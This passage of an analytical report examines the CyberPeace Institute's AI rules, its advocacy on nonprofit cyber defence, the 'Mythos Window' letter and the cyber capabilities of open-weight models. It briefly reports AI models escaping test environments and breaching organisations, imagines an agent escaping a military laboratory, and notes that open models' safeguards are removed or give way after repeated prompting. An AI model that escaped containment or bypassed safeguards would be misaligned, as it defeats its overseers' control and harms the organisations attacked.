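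Leimgruber and Lazar's main example is an imaginary online counselling service for survivors of gender-based violence. An AI system reads each first request, offers self-help material and passes urgent cases to human counsellors. The nonprofit has trained it on survivors' accounts of abuse, their locations and assessments of their mental health. People can sometimes bypass a model's safeguards, and Leimgruber and Lazar consider how this could affect survivors. The system might reveal private testimony, which could allow an abuser to identify or find a survivor. It might encourage self-harm in a person who had asked for help coping. It might also mark so many cases as urgent that counsellors reached people in real crisis too late. Some survivors would probably stop asking for help.

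The exposure of testimony is the most credible of these harms, because the Vastaamo case showed what happens when therapy notes leak. The risk depends heavily on whether the nonprofit trains its model on testimony, since a model cannot repeat training data it never had. A service that sorts requests may not need real accounts of abuse. Leimgruber and Lazar recommend collecting and keeping as little data as possible, and they want nonprofits to have safe places to test their models without live data.

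AI models can also give harmful advice or sort requests wrongly without being attacked. The article considers false alarms but not the opposite error, in which the system treats an urgent case as routine. That could be worse for the person concerned, because a counsellor might not see the request in time. The Institute's harm methodology would count the injury equally whether an attack or negligence caused it. A nonprofit planning such a service therefore has as much reason to check its ordinary error rate as its resistance to attackers.

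Leimgruber and Lazar do not name a nonprofit that has experienced any of this. A simpler risk is probably more common already. Duguin warned in the Xarxanet interview that staff "inadvertently leak sensitive data into ungoverned AI tools", for instance by uploading beneficiaries' details to a public chatbot. The organisation then no longer controls who stores the data or for how long, and it may never learn that a staff member shared it. Duguin gave no figures, but the Institute had seen staff take up such tools quickly. The CyberPeace Institute wrote in a blog post that when it asked its own teams about AI in 2023, it found that "we were all using ChatGPT".

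### The Institute's rules for its own use of AI

The Institute was already trying to write rules for itself when it consulted its teams. Its first attempt drew on existing work about AI ethics and was too general to guide daily work, so it started again from what its staff did. The CyberPeace Institute (2023) published the result on 20 September 2023. In the foreword, Duguin wrote that it would be "ironic" to call for regulation and accountability while treating the Institute's own use of technology "as a free ride".

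The document's five principles are to commit to open source, develop human expertise, keep humans at the centre of production and decisions, protect the quality of knowledge, and uphold security and privacy. The Institute also promised to document any use of AI in its products and services.

The principle about humans matters most for what came later. It divides the Institute's work into stages in which staff collect data, turn it into information, and use that information to produce knowledge or make decisions. AI may help to gather data and synthesise information, but knowledge and decisions must "never occur through the sole use of AI". The Institute also committed to human oversight "in each step of our processes", which is stricter because it covers the early stages too.

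In a later post, the CyberPeace Institute explains how it turned these principles into an internal policy. Staff went through six areas of work, such as research, recruitment and coding, and listed what each principle allowed and forbade in each area. Under the policy, a person must review and approve AI-generated content before the Institute publishes it or uses it for a decision. For communications work, staff may not put login details or personal information into AI prompts, including email addresses and IP addresses, the numbers that identify devices on the internet.

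By 2026 the Institute was using AI far more heavily. Duguin told Xarxanet that its AI agents "collect massive amounts of data and automate threat analysis", which gives technical staff more time for urgent problems and lowers the cost of protecting each additional nonprofit. The rules clearly allow the data collection, but whether they allow the analysis depends on what the agents produce. An agent that groups suspicious emails for an analyst to examine is synthesising information. If it concludes that a particular nonprofit is under attack, and the Institute acts on or publishes that conclusion without a human check, AI alone has produced knowledge. Duguin did not say who checks the agents' conclusions.

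Two smaller rules may also cause difficulty. Analysts identify phishing campaigns largely by email and IP addresses, so a ban on entering these into AI tools would be hard to keep if it covered threat analysis as well as communications. The Institute also promised to protect entry-level jobs, reasoning that today's experts learned by doing "somewhat repetitive or boring tasks". Sorting through alerts is one such task, and agents now do some of it.

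The plan for incident response is harder to reconcile with the rules. Duguin wants to offer "real-time, automated incident response to thousands of nonprofits", several times the 700 or so that the volunteer programme had reached by mid-2026. Responding to an attack means making decisions, such as whether to lock an account, block a sender or disconnect a server. Automating the response doesn't have to involve AI. If people write a fixed rule in advance, for example that a login from a known criminal server locks the account, they have made the decision and software carries it out. But if an AI system assesses each situation and acts on its own judgement, it makes the decision alone, which the 2023 promise forbids.

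The Institute's own view of the threat makes this conflict difficult to avoid. Duguin argues that AI-driven attacks can now move faster than people can respond. If he is right, a service that waits for human approval will often be too late, though there is less need to automate the decisions if he exaggerates the speed. Mistakes would also do harm. DonorPerfect's managers cut off 11,000 customers just by taking their system down as a precaution. An automated system that wrongly disconnected a clinic's server could do some of the harm the Institute exists to prevent.

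As a workable compromise, the Institute could let AI take small, reversible steps that staff and the nonprofit had approved beforehand, and require a person's consent for anything that interrupts a service. This would arguably respect the ban on decisions by AI alone. It would fit less well with the promise of oversight in each step, since people would supervise the system as a whole and review many of its actions only afterwards. The 2023 document describes its principles as "subject to change", so the Institute could revise that promise openly before it launches the service.

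## What the Institute asks of governments, donors and AI developers

The Institute has made two main sets of requests related to AI. In June 2024, Duguin asked the UN Security Council to hold attackers to account. Two years later, the Institute and dozens of other signatories asked donors, governments and technology companies to strengthen nonprofits before attackers got much better AI.

### The requests to the Security Council

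Duguin ended his speech with three requests, according to the CyberPeace Institute's text:

1. Put existing laws, norms and sanctions into practice, mainly by documenting violations openly, and look ahead to prevent the misuse of AI.
2. Name the perpetrators of attacks, so that governments can enforce sanctions and choose their response.
3. Measure the harm from cyberattacks comprehensively.

Existing rules mostly cover attacks regardless of the tools used, so a state that attacks a hospital with AI agents breaks the same norms as one that uses human hackers. Governments can therefore respond without waiting for a treaty on AI. Attribution may deter attackers who fear sanctions or prosecution. Measuring harm would help governments decide which attacks deserve a strong response.

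All of this works better against attackers who have something to lose, such as governments and their contractors, but AI is also turning much smaller groups into capable attackers. *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026) says that Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 covered a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who produced exploits. Sanctions would probably do little to stop students. Anthropic disrupted both operations, so a developer can sometimes restrain attackers whom the Security Council could not.

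Duguin claimed that "there cannot be de-escalation without attribution". He was speaking of the war in Ukraine, and asked how anyone would make the many groups involved stop their cyberattacks if the fighting ended. The claim is convincing in that case, because a government cannot stop a group that nobody has identified.

This argument is less convincing for an attack that starts by accident, a possibility Duguin raised in the same speech. In the Hugging Face incident, the victim could start containing the attack without attribution, which it needed only to settle the matter afterwards. The incident was not isolated. *Tech giants urge global response to AI cybersecurity threats* (Crellin, 2026) reports that AI models had escaped test environments and breached multiple organisations by late August. Anthropic has tightened its monitoring and test environments after incidents involving its own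 models.

Attribution usually helps with de-escalation, but it is not always necessary and is sometimes not enough. If an AI agent escaped from one country's military laboratory and damaged a hostile state's power grid, correct attribution could provoke retaliation unless the victim also had evidence about intent and some assurance that the operator could stop the agent. A prompt private admission would probably do more good than a public accusation. Deterrence would do little to prevent such an accident, although the prospect of blame might make laboratories more careful.

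### From the 2024 call to the 2026 letter

The Institute's requests on behalf of nonprofits began without AI. In 2024 it published the Nonprofits' Call for Cybersecurity with the International Civil Society Centre's *Open Letter to Governments, Corporations and Philanthropies*. The 43 signatories included the heads of Transparency International, Reporters Without Borders and Doctors Without Borders USA. They asked for five things:

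- a specialised fund for nonprofits' cybersecurity
- a commitment from states to identify and pursue those who attack nonprofits
- a public promise from states not to attack nonprofits themselves, including with spyware or disinformation
- public documentation of the harm
- formal recognition of civil society as "global critical infrastructure"

*Racing the Cyber Clock*, the 2026 letter, presents AI as the reason this call "now has a deadline". It is undated but was circulating by late July 2026. The version that the International Civil Society Centre published has 45 signatories, including leaders of Sightsavers, World YWCA and CeSIA, a French AI safety centre. Although the heading refers to "civil society leaders", the list also includes an audit manager at Canada Post and a technology risk associate at the accounting firm EY. The heads of Transparency International and Reporters Without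 Borders are not on the list.

The letter's argument has four premises:

1. Models such as Anthropic's Mythos can find vulnerabilities and speed up attacks as nothing could before.
2. These capabilities are not yet widely available.
3. They will become so, including to criminals, after a "Mythos Window" of 6 to 12 months in which defenders have the advantage.
4. Large companies are already investing in defensive AI, so without similar investment nonprofits will be the least protected.

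Good evidence supports the first premise. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes it as an improvement on earlier models, most of all in simulated attacks that take many steps.

The second premise needed some qualification even when the letter appeared. In June, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and told CyberScoop that it was the "same underlying model" as Mythos. Anthropic routed cybersecurity questions to an older, weaker model. By that summer, the public could already use the model, and only safeguards kept people from using its hacking skills.

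The signatories offer no data for the fourth premise, which is a comparison. Many nonprofits are certainly poorly protected. Duguin explained in Brunswick Review's *The Guardians of Good Works* that security companies take no interest in nonprofits because they cannot pay, and that states "absolutely" do not support them. Hall (2026) similarly considers civil society's greatest weakness in cyber defence to be economic rather than technical. But small businesses and local governments also lack money and staff, and nobody seems to have compared them with nonprofits systematically.

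More money would also solve only part of the problem. A Microsoft engineer who volunteered for the Institute found that some nonprofits had not turned on security features in products they already used. And a charity whose own security was excellent could still have lost its donors' data in the autumn 2026 attacks on fundraising platforms.

### The four calls

From these premises the signatories draw four calls:

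- **Core funding.** Donors should pay for digital resilience as part of an organisation's development, as they would for governance, and stop treating it as overhead.
- **Stronger organisations.** Donors and AI companies should help nonprofits to hire and train people, run exercises, and control "Shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's oversight.
- **Shared defences.** Donors should invest in services that no single nonprofit could afford, such as centres for exchanging warnings and AI systems that find vulnerabilities and speed up the response to attacks.
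- **Inclusion in collective defence.** Governments and companies should bring nonprofits into the networks in which they already share intelligence, rehearse crises and coordinate their response.

The letter does not specify an amount of money or a way to judge whether its calls have succeeded. It also leaves out two demands from 2024 that only states could meet, to pursue attackers and to promise not to attack nonprofits, and shifts the emphasis from restraining attackers to protecting their targets.

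Core funding and stronger organisations would come too late for a window of a few months, because recruiting specialists and changing how donors write their budgets usually takes years. Adding nonprofits to an existing warning network could take only weeks. If the signatories are right about the timing, shared defences and inclusion should come first, although the letter lists them last. But shared defences require nonprofits to disclose breaches, and Hall observes that many still treat these as taboo because they fear for their reputation.

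The signatories recommend the Common Good Cyber Fund to donors without a strategy of their own. The Institute has an interest in this advice because it has a grant from the fund, which it is using to expand its volunteer programme, according to the Internet Society's *The Organizations on the Front Lines of a Safer Internet*. The letter does not mention the grant. The fund may still be a good choice, but donors should know about the connection.

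### Has the Mythos Window closed?

When the window closes depends partly on when it opened. If it opened with the announcement of Mythos Preview in April 2026, it would close between October 2026 and April 2027. The signatories also write of investments over "the next 6–12 months", and if that period is counted from late July, the window would close between January and July 2027.

The best test is how quickly open-weight models catch up, since attackers can remove their safeguards. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model from June 2026, matched the best closed models of four months earlier on 70 short tasks, and got about as far as a model almost seven months older on the main simulated network. AISI warned that the result did not predict whether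 open models would match Mythos's unusually large jump.

Kimi K3, another Chinese model, came closer within weeks. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it on the same 32-step simulated attack that Mythos had completed in three of ten attempts. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed it once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it six and seven times. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It was much weaker at writing exploits. In 41 tasks on flaws in the software that runs Chrome's web pages, it never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so about 20 times.

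Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, the successor to its GLM-5.2 model, on 14 August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed releasing the model's weights for two weeks because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Ahmed's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic judged at the end of September that GLM-5.3 had "Mythos-class" hacking abilities and weak safeguards. If Anthropic is right, the window lasted less than five months from April and closed about a month after the letter began to circulate.

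Barry gives a slightly less alarming estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, placing GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier. Counting back from August gives January or February, before Mythos appeared. Anthropic knows Mythos better than any outside tester, but it also competes with Z.ai and benefits if open models look dangerous. Even on Barry's estimate, an open model as capable as Mythos would be due in October or November 2026 if the gap held steady. The letter's forecast of 6 to 12 months was therefore reasonable counted from April, but probably too long counted from July.

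Closed models have also kept improving. Kovacs (2026) reports in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* that in early December OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra beat the hardest simulated network that AISI had built. Defenders who can use the newest models therefore still have better tools than attackers who rely on open ones. If closed models keep improving, that advantage may never fully disappear.

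An attacker does not need the best model to break into a small charity's network if it runs old software and nobody is watching it. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could already attack small, weakly defended systems on its own once someone had given it initial access. The model's developer had planned to release the weights by 27 July, at about the time the letter was circulating. Before donors could have acted on the request, the least protected nonprofits had largely lost the advantage that the signatories hoped to use.

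Better tools for defenders can create new work for such organisations. In October 2026 researchers disclosed so many critical vulnerabilities that some called the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, thinks the strain on emergency security teams may be a sign of "the system working", as people rush to repair the internet. But each disclosure also informs attackers, so an organisation that is slow to install patches may be in more danger after a flaw becomes public.

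### The AI companies' "limited window"

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and more than 100 other companies published a similar warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their letter, OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, begins, "We have a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses." The companies expected AI-enabled attacks to become far more widespread "in the coming months".

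This supports the Institute's sense of urgency, though many of the signatories sell defensive AI. Both letters also include several of the same remedies, such as funding, shared intelligence and hands-on help for organisations that cannot afford their own defences.

The Institute and the companies differ on who should get the help. The companies single out hospitals, water utilities and local governments, and ask AI developers to support "under-resourced critical-infrastructure defenders". They never mention nonprofits or civil society. If governments granted the 2024 demand to recognize nonprofits as critical infrastructure, nonprofits would have a claim to help that the companies have already endorsed. Duguin was still asking for that recognition in his 2026 interview with Xarxanet.

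The companies also asked for more accountability than the nonprofits did. They asked governments to "impose costs on attackers" and AI developers to make the identities of AI agents traceable. Traceability would help with the attribution that Duguin requested in 2024, particularly after an accident, when the operator is not trying to hide. It would help less against a criminal who runs an open-weight model privately. The Institute could sensibly adopt the traceability request, which is more specific than its own request on attribution.

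### What it asks of AI developers

The Institute's most distinctive request to AI developers is that they give nonprofits secure, fully featured tools. Leimgruber and Lazar call this a "core ethical obligation" and argue that companies should not leave nonprofits with "lite" or "free" versions that lack critical protections. They want a nonprofit in Nairobi to have the same safeguards as one in New York. Duguin told Xarxanet that technology companies should offer free enterprise licences on a large scale, support open-source defensive tools and share threat intelligence. The 2026 letter adds that teaching nonprofits to use AI is not the same as protecting them from attackers who use it.

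The case for full versions is strong where a company already sells the protection, because giving it to one more charity costs little. But Leimgruber and Lazar do not name a product that lacks a critical protection, so it is hard to know how common the problem is. The Microsoft engineer's experience also suggests that a full version does little good if nobody configures it. Leimgruber and Lazar partly address this by asking nonprofits to require security reviews when they buy AI systems and to plan for incidents involving AI.

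Nearly all these requests are about access, funding and support. The Institute does not ask developers to stop building models that can hack, to delay releasing them, or to release them only after they pass an outside test. The closest it came to asking for such a limit was in 2024, when Duguin asked states in general terms to prevent the misuse of AI.

This seems inconsistent with Duguin's view that the risk of an autonomous cyberattack is "unacceptable", since one would then expect him to ask the companies creating the risk to address it. The Institute has a practical reason to concentrate on defence. A nonprofit in Geneva cannot stop a laboratory in Beijing from publishing a model, and better security helps no matter who attacks. Its dependence on technology companies could also make it reluctant to ask for limits, though there is no evidence that it has. Others wanted civil society to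 have more than protection. In April 2026, Scorah and Petras (2026) argued in *Anthropic Warned Big Companies About Mythos* that workers and watchdogs needed "a seat at the table".

### Open source and the fear of spread

In its 2023 AI policy, which mostly governs its own work, the CyberPeace Institute committed itself to supporting open-source generative AI and to "ensuring that AI regulation will safeguard such an open-source model". Its main reasons were that open development widens access to good models and lets outsiders audit both the models and their training data.

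Three years later, the Institute warned of what would happen once Mythos's capabilities became widely available. Open models are the most direct way for those capabilities to spread, though the letter does not mention them. The Mythos Window exists only because the strongest models are closed. If Anthropic had published Mythos's weights in April, as a strict open-source policy would favour, defenders would have had no head start.

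The best argument for open models is especially relevant to nonprofits, because an organisation that runs a model on its own computers does not have to send survivors' testimony or activists' names to a company. The Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights* argues that open-source tools protect democracy advocates from exposing sensitive data to companies or regimes. Nobody can withdraw or change a self-hosted model without the user's consent. Open models can also be far cheaper. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, AISI calculated that the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. A charity could use savings of that size to check its systems much more often.

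The strongest argument against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can undo it. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and improve its safeguards, but AISI points out that a company permanently loses these options once it releases the weights. By contrast, a developer that mistakenly keeps a model closed for six months delays access by only six months. The safeguards that remain after a release are weak. DeepSeek V4-Pro sometimes refused AISI's hacking tasks, but usually complied after a few more attempts.

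The Institute could reconcile these positions by supporting open release for most models and asking developers to hold back the few that make attacks much easier until defenders have had time to prepare. Z.ai's two-week delay set a small precedent, though two weeks gives a charity very little time. Nonprofits would keep most of the benefits of open models, because summarising interviews or translating documents does not require a model that can write exploits. The approach would work less well for defence, because the skills needed to find a flaw overlap heavily with those needed to exploit it. It would also require every leading developer to take part.

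The audit argument is weaker for many open-weight models than the 2023 policy implies, because a developer can publish a model's weights without its training data. The Institute does not appear to have revised the commitment or explained how it fits with the letter. It should, because governments deciding whether to restrict open models could quote the Institute to support either choice.

### Its part in AI governance

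The Institute has a longer record in negotiations on cybersecurity than in those on AI. Its clearest involvement in treaty-making was over the UN convention on cybercrime. In February 2024 it signed ARTICLE 19's *Open letter to the Chair of the Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime* (2024) alongside Human Rights Watch and the International Chamber of Commerce. It also signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord's *Open letter of the multistakeholder community to the Chair of AHC*, which urged governments to consider withholding support from the draft. The signatories feared that the treaty would authorise broad data collection, increase censorship and put legitimate security researchers at legal risk. The General Assembly nonetheless adopted the convention in December 2024.

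These letters were not about AI, but the treaty could affect it indirectly, because researchers who use AI to look for vulnerabilities need the same legal protection as those who search by hand. The Institute's 2024 evidence to a UN working group on cybersecurity also concerned its data on attacks in general, not AI specifically.

The Institute's contributions on AI itself are fewer and mostly short: the paragraph in the Security Council speech, Leimgruber and Lazar's article for the UN's crime research institute, Duguin's statement for the Paris Peace Forum and the 2026 letter. The 2023 policy mentions the EU AI Act only to note that the Institute was monitoring it. There seems to be no public evidence that the Institute influenced the Act or the Global Digital Compact, the UN's 2024 agreement on digital cooperation. Its part in Geneva's many meetings on AI is poorly documented.

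Of the Institute's requests, the one for funding most closely matches what later happened. In its 2024 call, the Institute asked for a specialised fund for nonprofits' cybersecurity, and the Common Good Cyber Fund now serves much of that purpose. Other organisations were campaigning for the same thing, so the Institute can claim at most a share of the credit. No government, donor or AI company appears to have made any public commitment in response to the 2026 letter.
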